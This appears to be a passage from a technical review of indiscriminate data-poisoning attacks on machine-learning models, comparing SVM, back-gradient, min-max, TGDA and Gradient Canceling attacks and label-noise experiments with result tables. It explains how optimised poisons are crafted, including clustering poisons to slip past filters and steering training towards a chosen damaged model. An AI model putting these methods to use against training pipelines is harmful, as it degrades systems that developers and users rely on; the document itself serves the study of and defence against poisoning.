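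One of their methods avoids differentiating through training. The attacker first finds decoy parameters, which have a high error on the test data but a low loss on the training data, and then looks for poisons that make training end at those parameters. Clusters of similar poisons also help the attacker evade filters that look for isolated examples, because each poison has close neighbours.

The IMDB result shows that a large training set does not by itself protect a linear model. The training set had 250 times as much clean data as those in the first SVM experiments, yet a 3% poison ratio caused a loss of 17 points, nearly six times the limit for the ideal learner.

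### The same attacks with more clean data

In their 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues ran the SVM and back-gradient attacks on the digits 1 and 7 with training sets of different sizes. They kept the poison ratio at 3%, which allows three poisons for 100 clean images and 300 for 10,000. Both attacks became less effective as the training set grew.

Results from separate papers suggest that the damage can be much smaller with a larger training set. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four newer attacks on SVMs that distinguish 1 from 7. The benchmark version of this task has 13,007 training images. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, the strongest attack raised the error from 1.2% to 3.6%. With 100 training images and a third of that ratio, Biggio and colleagues had raised the error by several times as much. The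 comparison is only approximate because the SVMs had different settings and the older figure comes from selected runs.

Lu and colleagues also attacked models that recognise all ten digits. They trained on 42,000 MNIST images and kept the other 18,000 for validation, so a 3% ratio allowed 1,260 poisons. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points for the back-gradient attack and for the improved min-max attack, one of Koh and colleagues' decoy-based methods.

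| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop, back-gradient | Hours to compute | Drop, improved min-max | Hours to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.53 | 27 | 2.79 | 19 |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.37 | 239 | 0.22 | 73 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.09 | 2,153 | 0.06 | 246 |

After 2,153 hours of computation (about 90 days), the back-gradient attack had lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. Logistic regression's accuracy fell by slightly less than the poison ratio.

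Lu and colleagues contrast these results with the attack's earlier success on 1,000 images. But that success was against logistic regression, and the convolutional network had already resisted the attack at that size. The small drops for networks in the table are therefore weak evidence about the effect of training set size. The experiment with 1s and 7s is better evidence because the researchers varied the size and kept the ratio constant.

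### Possible reasons for the weaker attacks

A classifier trained on 100 images depends heavily on which images were drawn, and one extra example can move its decision boundary a long way. Biggio and colleagues found that the error varied widely between random draws of the data and attributed this to the small training and validation sets. The gap between the best of five attempts and an ordinary attempt also suggests that luck mattered. With more data, random draws resemble each other more, so an attacker has fewer lucky cases to exploit.

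A theorem by Suya and colleagues compares the best possible attack on a finite training set with the best possible attack on the whole distribution the set was drawn from. For linear models with a suitably regularised loss, the difference in damage shrinks towards zero as the training set grows at a fixed poison ratio. By their formulas, the bound on this difference falls only with the fourth root of the number of clean examples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

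The worst-case damage therefore settles at a level that depends on the task and the ratio, rather than continuing to fall towards zero. For 1s and 7s that level appears to be low, which would explain why an attack that worked well on 100 images did little on thousands. Nobody has confirmed this directly. A proper test would run a near-optimal attack on many random training sets of each size and compare the averages.

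Larger training sets slow down the SVM and back-gradient attacks, which optimise poisons one at a time. At a fixed ratio, the attacker needs more poisons, and each takes longer to optimise because the attacker has to retrain on more data. Lu and colleagues point out that experiments on small subsets can hide how long an attack would take on the full data. Their own attack, which generates all the poisons together, lowered the accuracy of the two networks by 1.50 and 1.11 points in a fraction of the time. The older attacks had clearly not found the most damaging poisons for networks, but the new attack differs in other ways too, so the number of poisons may not be the main reason they fell short.

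For linear models, the search for the best poisons should not become much harder as the poison budget grows. Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker on a two-class SVM or logistic regression needs only two distinct poisons, one for each class, copied many times. Such a pair can produce any parameters that a more varied set of the same size could, provided that a mixture of two permitted poisons is also permitted. The attacker therefore optimises two examples whether the budget is 3 or 750. Suya and colleagues also found that the four newer attacks usually did similar damage on the same data set. This suggests that they are not all far from the best possible attack, though they could share a weakness.

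The difference between models may arise because attacks that rely on a convex loss work poorly on neural networks, and the table supports this explanation. All three models had the same training images and the same ratio, yet the improved min-max attack, which relies on a convex loss, did more than 40 times as much damage to logistic regression as to the convolutional network. The back-gradient attack does not rely on a convex loss, but it only approximates the effect of full training, and it fared almost as badly. This explanation cannot account for the decline of the SVM attack on 1s and 7s, because an SVM is convex at every training set size.

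Networks may also be harder to damage by any method. Koh and colleagues observed that regularisation, which restricts a model's parameters to limit the effect of any one example, can make a linear model more vulnerable. A restricted model cannot fit a small group of poisons separately, so it fits the clean data less well. By the same reasoning, a large network may be able to fit the poisons and still classify clean images correctly. None of these experiments tested this on networks.

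### Attacks on single images

Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned 1% of each training set and varied the set's size from 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each attack succeeded. Feature collision and convex polytope target one chosen test image, using poisons whose internal representation in the network is close to the target's. The other two are backdoor attacks.

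| Attack | 5 poisons in 500 images | 50 in 5,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

Three of the four attacks became more successful with more data, and one became much less successful. Part of the variation comes from the training procedure, since each attack ran in the setting of its original paper. The clean-label backdoor had to work on a network trained from scratch, while the convex polytope attack only had to alter the last layer of an already trained network. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with one common procedure. Success rates were much lower, and none rose or fell steadily. The convex polytope attack, for example, went from 19% with 5 poisons to 33% with 25 and 4% with 500.

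These results are consistent with the decline for 1s and 7s. Clean data may contain little that contradicts poison aimed at one image or trigger, so such an attack can benefit from more poisons even if their share of the training set stays constant. The results do show, however, that larger training sets do not weaken every kind of poisoning at a fixed share.

### Why some linear models resist

Training set size is a poor guide to which tasks are vulnerable. The SVM for film reviews lost 17 points with 25,000 training examples, while the one for 1s and 7s lost 2.4 points with about half as many. Suya and colleagues explain such differences by three properties of the task. They measure all three along the direction in which the clean linear classifier separates the classes, so that each example becomes a single number, its score:

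- Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class.
- The permitted range is the distance between the lowest and highest scores that a poison can have. It depends on the kind of data and on any filter the developer uses.

A simple model with one input shows why the separation and spread of the classes matter. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the classifier puts its threshold halfway between the two averages. If the averages are six standard deviations apart, the clean error is 0.1%, and an attacker who shifts the threshold by one standard deviation raises it to 1.1%. If the averages are only two standard deviations apart, the same shift raises the error from 16% to 26%, because many more examples lie near the threshold.

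Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack on this model, which places all the poisons at the two ends of the permitted range with the wrong labels. With a small budget, the poisons only shift the classifier's threshold. With a large enough budget or a wide enough range, they can reverse its predictions. Reversal is harder when the classes are well separated.

For linear models with any number of inputs, they proved an upper limit on the damage. Training chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned model's total loss cannot exceed what the clean model would have on the same mixture of data. With *ε* for the poison ratio, this gives:

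error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + *ε* × (largest possible loss of a poison under the clean model)

The argument resembles the one for the ideal learner's limit of *k/n*, except that each poison counts by its loss instead of as one mistake. For an SVM, the largest loss in the bound is one plus the permitted range. With a poison ratio of 3%, poisoning adds at most 15 points to the clean loss if the range is 4, but if the range is 100, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

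This limit depends on the number of clean examples only through the ratio, so the dilution argument holds for linear models as long as the permitted range is bounded.

The measurements on real data sets largely fit this account. The table shows the strongest attack's effect on an SVM at a 3% poisoning ratio. It also lists separation divided by spread and separation divided by permitted range. Data sets with higher values of both should be more resistant.

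| Task | Clean error | Increase in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
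| Enron without borderline messages | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

For 1s and 7s, the permitted range is about four times the distance between the classes, while for Enron it is about 100 times, because pixel values have a fixed maximum but an email can repeat a word many times. Clean error does not predict vulnerability. The census classifier had the highest clean error and lost little accuracy, while the filtered Enron classifier had the lowest and lost the most. The two measures do not rank the datasets perfectly, since the census data have the highest values on both but lost slightly more accuracy than the two most resistant digit pairs.

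These are correlations across seven tasks, and Suya and colleagues do not claim to have proved a cause. Two further experiments are consistent with the correlations. In one, filtering the Enron data before training raised separation divided by range from 0.01 to 0.11 and lowered the error after poisoning from 34.8% to 28.8%. Most of the damage remained, perhaps because the classes were still as poorly separated as before.

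In the other experiment, they trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using image features from neural networks of varying quality. Features from better networks separated the two classes more clearly, and poisoning did less damage to the classifiers trained on them. Across the networks, the increase in error had a correlation of −0.98 with each of the two measures.

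## Random and flipped labels in deep image classifiers

Wrong labels are the easiest indiscriminate poison to produce, because an attacker needs no computation and no knowledge of the model. Careless annotators make the same kind of error by accident. Deep image classifiers tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are scattered over many classes and enough correct labels remain. They do much worse when similar images mostly carry the same wrong label.

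### Flipping labels at a 3% ratio

Lu and colleagues used label flipping as a baseline for their optimised attacks. With a 3% poison budget, they could add 1,260 mislabelled copies on MNIST and 1,050 on CIFAR-10.

| Data set and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 |
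| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer network) | 94.95% | 0.16 |

The drop in accuracy for ResNet-18 is equal to 16 of the 10,000 test images, and the drop for the convolutional network on MNIST is equal to one image. Differences this small could be chance variation between training runs. Logistic regression lost 30 times as much accuracy as the three-layer network at the same ratio.

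### Many random labels for each correct one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, had already tested far more label noise. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled copies of each. Some random labels are correct by chance, so the share of wrong labels is slightly below the poison fraction.

| Data set | Random labels per correct label | Poison fraction | Share of all labels that are wrong | Accuracy |
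|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 99% | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91% | 82% | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 83% | over 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five most probable labels. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these amounts of noise lowered the best networks' accuracy by only about 10 percentage points.

Larger networks lost less accuracy. With 100 random labels per correct one on MNIST, a single-layer perceptron fell to about 40% accuracy, while a four-layer convolutional network stayed above 90%. Mislabelled images did more harm when they resembled the ones the model would classify. When Rolnick and colleagues gave random CIFAR-10 labels to images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, accuracy fell by about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Images of random pixels did no noticeable damage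 in any amount tested.

For each noise level, Rolnick and colleagues trained with several learning rates, which set the size of each parameter update, and reported the best result. The best rate fell as the noise increased, so a developer who kept the usual rate might have lost more accuracy than in the reported results.

### Why scattered errors cancel

Suppose a ten-class training set contains 200 similar images of cats. Half have the correct label, and the other half have labels drawn at random from the nine wrong classes.

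1. Each correctly labelled image has a gradient that moves the parameters towards the answer "cat". These 100 gradients point in similar directions and add up.
2. The wrong labels are split nine ways, so about 11 images favour "dog", 11 favour "truck" and so on. Their gradients point in different directions and largely cancel.
3. Training settles where the model's probabilities match the mix of labels, at about 50% for "cat" and 5.6% for each of the other classes.
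4. The classifier outputs the most probable class, which is still "cat". The errors have lowered its confidence but not its accuracy.

If all 100 wrong labels are "dog", their gradients add up just as those of the 100 correct "cat" labels do. The probabilities settle at 50% for each animal, and the classifier is right only about half the time. But with 120 correct labels and 80 wrong ones, "cat" gets the higher probability.

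*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) found evidence for the third step. A convolutional network's output probabilities tended to match the mix of labels on similar training images, so its answer was usually the most common label among them. A nearest-neighbour classifier works the same way, by taking a vote among the most similar training examples.

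The voting picture also shows why more data helps. Suppose 45% of cat images are labeled "dog". In a random group of 100 similar cat images, the wrong label wins about 16% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, but in a group of 1,000 it wins less than 0.1% of the time. With a large enough training set, accuracy stays high for any share of wrong labels below one half and drops abruptly at one half.

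Liu and Jin (2026) measured the cancellation directly in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*. They compared the gradients of pairs of examples using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.52 for pairs of correct examples and 0.001 for pairs of corrupted ones. With half the examples corrupted, doubling the batch (the examples whose gradients are averaged for one update) from four to eight multiplied the combined gradient of the correct examples by 1.9 and that of the corrupted examples by 1.5. They took these measurements on a language model before any training, so the results support the mechanism but do not show how it develops in an image classifier.

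Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made an image classifier more robust to label noise. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the noisy labels with their average effect on the loss, accuracy on MNIST did not fall as the noise increased. This suggests that random labels do damage because their effects don't fully cancel within a finite batch.

### Consistent flips

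Liu and Jin also compared random label errors with consistent ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In the consistent version, every wrong label was the class after the true one in the list, so all mislabelled images of a class received the same label. The table gives test accuracy.

| Share of wrong labels | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, consistent | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, consistent |
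|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.30% | 94.17% | 78.96% | 75.54% |
| 9% | 95.11% | 94.15% | 77.33% | 75.83% |
| 23% | 90.18% | 91.28% | 67.68% | 74.05% |
| 33% | 89.19% | 87.99% | 63.71% | 62.44% |
| 50% | 85.35% | 40.72% | 61.65% | 33.39% |

When up to a third of the labels were wrong, consistent flips did no more damage than random ones, apart from small differences, and the clean baselines already differed by 3.4 points on CIFAR-100. When half the labels were consistently flipped, making the wrong label as common as the right one, accuracy collapsed. A classifier that chose at random between the two labels would score about 47% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than the trained networks did.

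Rolnick and colleagues had found a similar threshold on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. They made one wrong class increasingly common for each digit. Accuracy stayed close to the level for uniform noise until that class was almost as common as the correct one. Choosing a wrong class that networks often confuse with the digit made little difference.

One result does not fit this pattern. Lu and colleagues flipped labels at a 100% ratio on MNIST, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points for the three-layer network and 0.07 for the convolutional one. Their stated rule replaces each digit *y* with 10 − *y*, so every mislabelled 3 becomes a 7. At a 100% ratio, eight of the ten digits should have as many wrong labels as correct ones, and accuracy should drop by about 40 points. Lu and colleagues cite the result as further evidence of robustness to label noise, but do not explain how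 the networks could have overcome these ties. The flips in the run may have been more scattered than the stated rule implies. The result is weak evidence about consistent flips until someone repeats the experiment.

### Errors concentrated on similar images

An attacker can make wrong labels the majority among similar images without mislabelling half the data set. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. Few dogs are poodles, but nearly all the training images that resemble a poodle would have the wrong label.

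A network trained on MNIST still reached almost 100% accuracy when 20% of the labels were wrong and the errors were scattered at random. When the errors were concentrated in groups of similar images, all flipped to the same label, accuracy fell to about 80%, a loss of about one percentage point for every 1% of labels changed.

This is much closer to the worst case in learning theory than the results for random flips. In principle, the same budget could spoil nearly twice as many images, because the attacker needs to flip only a little more than half the labels in each group. An attacker who can only add examples needs about as many poisons in each group as there are clean images, and the total damage is again about *k/n*. At a 3% ratio, that would be a loss of 3 points, compared with the 0.16 points that ResNet-18 lost to the baseline flips.

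In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) compared random label errors with errors made by a model, which nobody designed to do harm. They used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and captions, to label tissue images as cancerous or healthy. It labelled 27.2% of them wrongly and tended to make the same mistake on similar images. To produce the random errors, they flipped 27.2% of the correct labels at random. They then trained networks on 1,000 expert labels plus 50,000 labels from either BiomedCLIP or the randomly flipped set.

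They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen cancerous image above a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training labels | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1,000 expert labels only | 0.936 |
| The same, plus 50,000 labels with random errors | 0.958 |
| The same, plus 50,000 labels with BiomedCLIP's errors | 0.854 |

Both sets of added labels contained about 13,600 errors. When the errors were random, adding the labels improved the model, because the correct labels helped more than the wrong ones hurt. When the errors were systematic, adding the labels made the model worse than leaving them out. The model had learned to imitate BiomedCLIP, whose own AUC was about 0.84. When BiomedCLIP's labels dominated, six network designs of very different sizes all had AUCs between 0.841 and 0.865, so a larger network did not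 solve the problem.

The damage also grew with the number of systematic errors. With 5,000 expert labels alone, the AUC was 0.970. Adding 1,000 BiomedCLIP labels lowered it to 0.954, adding 5,000 lowered it to 0.937, and adding 50,000 lowered it to 0.874. The first 1,000 did the most harm per label.

Systematic label errors can do less damage than random ones. On chest X-rays with 15 possible findings, random flips at a rate of 28.3% gave an AUC 0.03 to 0.04 lower than BiomedCLIP's labels did. Most of the findings are rare, and if 10 of 1,000 patients have a condition, flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 7 true positives and 280 false ones. BiomedCLIP labelled each X-ray only as normal or abnormal, but those labels were at least somewhat related to most of the diseases.

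### The cost in correct labels

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) restates the factor of 1/(1 − 2η)² from learning theory as an effective training set size, where *D* examples with labels flipped at random at a rate η are equivalent to *D*(1 − 2η)² clean ones. The MNIST experiments allow a rough test of this formula.

Let α be the number of random labels added per correct one. With two classes, half the random labels are wrong, so η = α/(2(1 + α)) and 1 − 2η = 1/(1 + α). With more classes, the correct label's share still exceeds any other label's by 1/(1 + α). The total number of examples needed should therefore grow in proportion to (1 + α)². Only one example in every 1 + α is clean, so the number of clean examples needed should grow in proportion to 1 + α.

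Rolnick and colleagues found that a convolutional network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy at α = 10, and 10,000 at α = 50. This fivefold increase is close to the predicted factor of 51/11, or about 4.6. The total number of training examples rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23, compared with a predicted 21.5. Across all noise levels, the number of correct labels needed rose slightly more than in proportion to the noise.

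The agreement is good for a formula about idealised learners, but the comparison uses approximate readings from one data set. If a developer has 10,000 correctly labelled digits, an attacker would have to add 500,000 randomly labelled ones just to hold accuracy down to 90%. Above the critical number of correct labels, accuracy levelled off quickly and networks trained at different noise levels reached similar results, as the theory predicts when a fixed fraction of labels is randomly wrong.

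The two-class formula overstates the harm from label errors when there are many classes, because each wrong class then receives only a small share of the errors. Xu and colleagues instead estimate a noisy label's value as the fraction of a correct label's information that it keeps. By their formula, labels that are wrong half the time keep none of the information with two classes, 22% with ten and 40% with 1,000. This may help explain why random errors do so little damage on ImageNet. But the formula is only a theoretical guide. Its values cannot exceed 100%, while the values that Xu and colleagues estimated for BiomedCLIP's labels from their experiments ranged from 61% to 384% of a correct label.

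Neither formula applies to systematic errors. Training on more labels from BiomedCLIP would bring a model closer to BiomedCLIP's accuracy rather than the experts', so some error would remain however many labels were added.

### A billion images with hashtags

Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) ran the largest early test in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*. They trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion Instagram images, but used a smaller set of about one billion images and 17,000 hashtags for the noise test. They replaced a share of the hashtags with random ones, drawing common hashtags more often than rare ones. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its internal features to recognise ImageNet classes.

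| Share of hashtags replaced | Loss of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | less than 1% |
| 25% | around 2% |
| 50% | 7.31% to 14.29%, depending on the number of classes |

The figures for 50% come from the review *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) and may be either relative reductions or percentage points. Each image had about two hashtags, so replacing 10% of the hashtags created roughly 200 million wrong ones.

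The experiment replaced correct hashtags with wrong ones, so part of the loss comes from having fewer correct hashtags. In the same study, accuracy rose by a roughly fixed amount each time the number of images grew by a given factor. If the hashtags had been removed instead of replaced, losing half of them should have lowered accuracy about 2.4 times as much as losing a quarter. The reported losses differ by a factor of at least 3.5, so the wrong hashtags probably also did some harm themselves, but the figures are so rounded that this is only a rough indication.

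The test provides limited evidence about poisoning for several reasons. The original hashtags already contained an unknown number of errors, so there was no clean model for comparison. The final classifier was trained on correct labels, so the test measured damage to the network's internal features, not to its final answers. Mahajan and colleagues attributed the robustness partly to underfitting, since a network trained on so many images lacks the capacity to fit them all closely. They concluded that label noise may be a limited problem with billions of images, but they did not repeat the test on smaller sets.

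### Training set size and memorised errors

Liu and Jin compared training on the full ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, with training on subsets of 10 and 100 of those classes that had a similar number of images per class. In the main design, they trained for longer as the noise increased, so that the model would process the same number of correct labels at every noise level. On the full data set, they also ran a version with a fixed amount of training.

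| Share of wrong labels | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes, longer training | 1,000 classes, fixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.30% | 64.52% | 73.78% | 73.78% |
| 9% | 62.50% | 63.36% | 73.53% | 72.99% |
| 23% | 58.93% | 57.56% | 73.65% | 72.30% |
| 33% | 54.56% | 57.22% | 73.68% | 71.85% |
| 50% | 50.79% | 45.92% | 74.78% | 71.09% |

When half the labels were wrong, accuracy fell by 11.5 points with 10 classes and by 18.6 points with 100. On the full data set, accuracy rose by a point, which Liu and Jin attribute to the longer training. They conclude that a large amount of correct data can overwhelm random errors.

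However, the training schedules differed in ways that could exaggerate the effect of size. At 50% noise, the full-ImageNet model trained for 600 passes through the data, twice as many as its clean baseline. The model with 100 classes trained for 150 passes, half as many as its baseline, with batches four times as large, so it made an eighth as many parameter updates. Liu and Jin enlarged the batches because training on the subsets was unstable, but the shorter training may explain part of the lost accuracy. The fixed-training result is easier to interpret. Replacing half the correct labels with random wrong ones lowered the full-ImageNet model's accuracy by 2.7 points.

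That figure may still understate the damage from a poisoned data set, because Liu and Jin redrew the label errors each time an image came up in training. Over 300 passes at a 50% error rate, each image had its correct label about 150 times. The model could average out the errors on each image and could not memorise any one wrong label. In a real poisoned data set, a mislabelled image keeps the same wrong label on every pass.

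Many of the other experiments also made memorisation difficult. Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images with conflicting labels, and Lu and colleagues added mislabelled copies of images while keeping the correctly labelled originals. Mahajan and colleagues trained for only about two passes over the data. Xu and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on correctly labelled validation images stopped improving. Rolnick and colleagues did compare repeated images with new ones on MNIST and found almost no difference, but MNIST is an easy task and the comparison used 2,500 correct labels. There is less evidence on harder tasks in which each wrong label belongs to a different image and training lasts for hundreds of passes.

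### Image generators and language models

Liu and Jin also trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into images step by step, to produce a CIFAR-10 picture of a requested class. A separate classifier checked whether each picture matched the request. The share that matched fell from 94.1% when the training labels were correct to 40.6% when half were wrong, although the quality of the pictures hardly changed. An image classifier trained with the same share of random errors still scored 85%.

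GPT-2, a small language model, lost comparatively little performance when half the words or word fragments it had to predict were random. Liu and Jin attribute the contrast to how much information the model receives. A classifier uses a whole image to choose one label, and a language model uses a long stretch of text to predict the next word or fragment, but a diffusion model has to produce a whole image from a single label. In a further test with flawed target texts, loss rose by 31.5% for a translation model with short inputs and by 17.9% for a summarisation model with long ones. The two models perform different tasks, so input length may not be the only cause.

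There is also a simpler explanation for the diffusion result. A classifier outputs only the most common label, which hides the errors, while a generator is supposed to reproduce the full range of its training examples. If half the images labelled "cat" show something else, a generator that has learned the data perfectly will draw a cat only half the time. On this account, the share of matching CIFAR-10 pictures should be 94.1% multiplied by the share of correct labels:

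| Share of wrong labels | Expected matches | Measured matches |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| 23% | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| 33% | 62.7% | 57.9% |
| 50% | 47.0% | 40.6% |

A model that faithfully imitated the mislabelled data would therefore show most of this decline. On CIFAR-100, matches fell from 65.2% to 17.0% at 50% noise, well below the 32.6% expected from imitation alone, so the wrong labels must also have made the classes harder to learn.

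## Optimised attacks on full image datasets

At a poison ratio of 3%, mislabelled images lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by only 0.16 points. The same number of optimised poisons lowered it by 5.5 points in Lu, Kamath and Yu's 2022 attack and by 13.7 points in their 2023 attack. They ran both attacks at several poison budgets, and the results are the best available record of how damage to deep image classifiers grows with the poison ratio. In the 2023 attack, the first 3% of poison causes most of the accuracy loss, although this is partly due to how the attack works.

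### TGDA and the developer's response

The 2022 attack is called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). Lu and colleagues treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poisons, and the developer follows by training on the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker wants the trained model to have a high loss on clean validation images, so the attacker has to work out how each change to the poisons will affect the trained model.

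TGDA calculates how a change to the poisons affects the validation loss using the same formula as the early attacks on support vector machines, but it avoids inverting the table of curvatures. It needs only one product involving the inverse, which an iterative method can approximate in steps whose computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The attacker alternates between adjusting the poisons and training a simulated copy of the developer's model on the new mixture. When Lu and colleagues left out the simulated retraining, the damage to a three-layer network on MNIST fell from 1.50 points to 0.02.

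The damage also depends on the attacker's goal. In a simpler version of the game, the attacker tries to raise the developer's training loss. Poisons can do this just by being hard to fit, while the model still classifies the clean images correctly. On MNIST at a 3% ratio, this version did no damage to the three-layer network.

The attacker produces thousands of poisons together by training a second network that turns ordinary training images into poisons. The labels stay correct, and the poisons made for neural networks look much like the originals. The running time doesn't depend on the poison budget, but the attack on ResNet-18 still took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. Lu and colleagues had to split the data into eight parts and attack each part separately, which may have weakened the attack because they could not coordinate poisons across parts.

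### Gradient Canceling and the choice of a damaged model

Editing a model's parameters directly could do far more damage than poisoning its training data with TGDA. On MNIST, TGDA changed the parameters of the three-layer network by 55% of their original size and lowered its accuracy by 1.50 points. When Lu and colleagues edited the parameters directly, a change of 50% lowered accuracy by 20 points. Much less accurate models therefore exist about as close to the clean model as the one TGDA produced. The 2023 paper investigates whether an attacker can produce them by poisoning alone.

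In Gradient Canceling, the attacker starts by choosing a damaged model as the target, and then looks for poisons that would make training stop there. Training stops where the average gradient is zero. At the target, the clean images have a gradient that would move the parameters back towards a better model, so the poisons need a gradient that offsets it:

average clean gradient + (*k/n*) × average poison gradient = 0

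The attacker adjusts the pixels of the poisons to bring this sum as close to zero as possible. The target stays fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to simulate retraining. Koh and colleagues had used the same idea against linear models, with targets made by flipping labels. Lu and colleagues made much more damaging targets by moving the clean model's parameters in the direction that raises its loss.

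Even if the gradient is zero at the target, a developer who trains from scratch may end up elsewhere, because the loss of a neural network has many points where the gradient is zero. The measured drops therefore come from retrained models.

### Damage at three budgets

The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points. The CIFAR-10 model is again the ResNet-18, with a clean accuracy of 94.95%. TinyImageNet has 100,000 small training images in 200 classes. The model for it is a deeper network, ResNet-34, with a clean accuracy of 66.65%.

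| Poison ratio | Poison fraction | CIFAR-10, TGDA | CIFAR-10, Gradient Canceling | TinyImageNet, TGDA | TinyImageNet, Gradient Canceling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 4.42 | 13.22 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 6.28 | 16.40 | 6.52 | 16.11 |
| 100% | 50% | 17.21 | 18.33 | 14.33 | 20.15 |

Gradient Canceling did more damage in every case. Its lead on CIFAR-10 was 8.2 points at the smallest budget and 1.1 points at the largest.

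Marginal damage is the accuracy lost for each percentage point added to the poison ratio. For Gradient Canceling on CIFAR-10, the accuracy drop grew by 2.67 points as the poison ratio rose from 3% to 10%, or 0.38 points for each percentage point added.

| Range of poison ratio | CIFAR-10, TGDA | CIFAR-10, Gradient Canceling | TinyImageNet, TGDA | TinyImageNet, Gradient Canceling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
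| 0% to 3% | 1.85 | 4.58 | 1.47 | 4.41 |
| 3% to 10% | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 10% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

With Gradient Canceling, the first 1,050 poisons on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 13.73 points, and the last 31,500 lowered it by another 1.93 points. Because each figure covers a wide range of poison ratios, it does not show, for instance, whether the damage rises steadily up to 3% or jumps at some smaller ratio.

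On CIFAR-10, TGDA's marginal damage dropped sharply after the first 3% but then stayed level, and total damage nearly tripled between ratios of 10% and 100%. When measured against the poison fraction instead, marginal damage more than doubled, from 0.12 to 0.27 points per 1%. On TinyImageNet, marginal damage kept falling, but more slowly than for Gradient Canceling.

Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 13.73 points with 1,050 poisons, so TGDA's poisons were less effective at small budgets than they could have been. With a tenth of the budget or less, better poisons could have done much of the damage that TGDA did at large budgets. TGDA's gains at large budgets therefore don't mean that such budgets are especially valuable to an attacker.

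### How much of the flattening is built in

Gradient Canceling steers training towards one damaged model, the target, so it is not expected to lower accuracy by more than that model would. On CIFAR-10, the target's accuracy was 21.69 points below the clean model's. The attack achieved 63% of that drop at a poison ratio of 3%, 76% at 10% and 85% at 100%. On TinyImageNet, where the target's drop was 24.77 points, the attack achieved 53%, 65% and 81% of it at the same ratios.

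This ceiling explains most of the flattening at large budgets. At the 10% budget on CIFAR-10, the attack was only 5.29 points short of the target. Even if it had reached the target at 100%, marginal damage between the two budgets would have averaged 0.06 points per percentage point of budget, compared with the measured 0.02. The ceiling matters less between 3% and 10%, where it allowed marginal damage of up to 1.14 points and the attack achieved 0.38.

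Lu and colleagues used one target per network at every budget. They chose it by testing which damaged models the attack could approach when given about the ratio their theory requires. An attacker with a 100% budget might do more damage by targeting a worse model, and one with a 3% budget by targeting a model that is easier to reach. If the best target were used at each budget, the damage curve would lie at or above the measured one and might have a different shape.

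Lu and colleagues used a smaller budget of 0.8% on MNIST when they tested defences. The table gives the marginal damage of Gradient Canceling without any defence.

| Range of poison ratio | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.8% | 10.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.8% to 3% | 6.7 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 3% to 10% | 5.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
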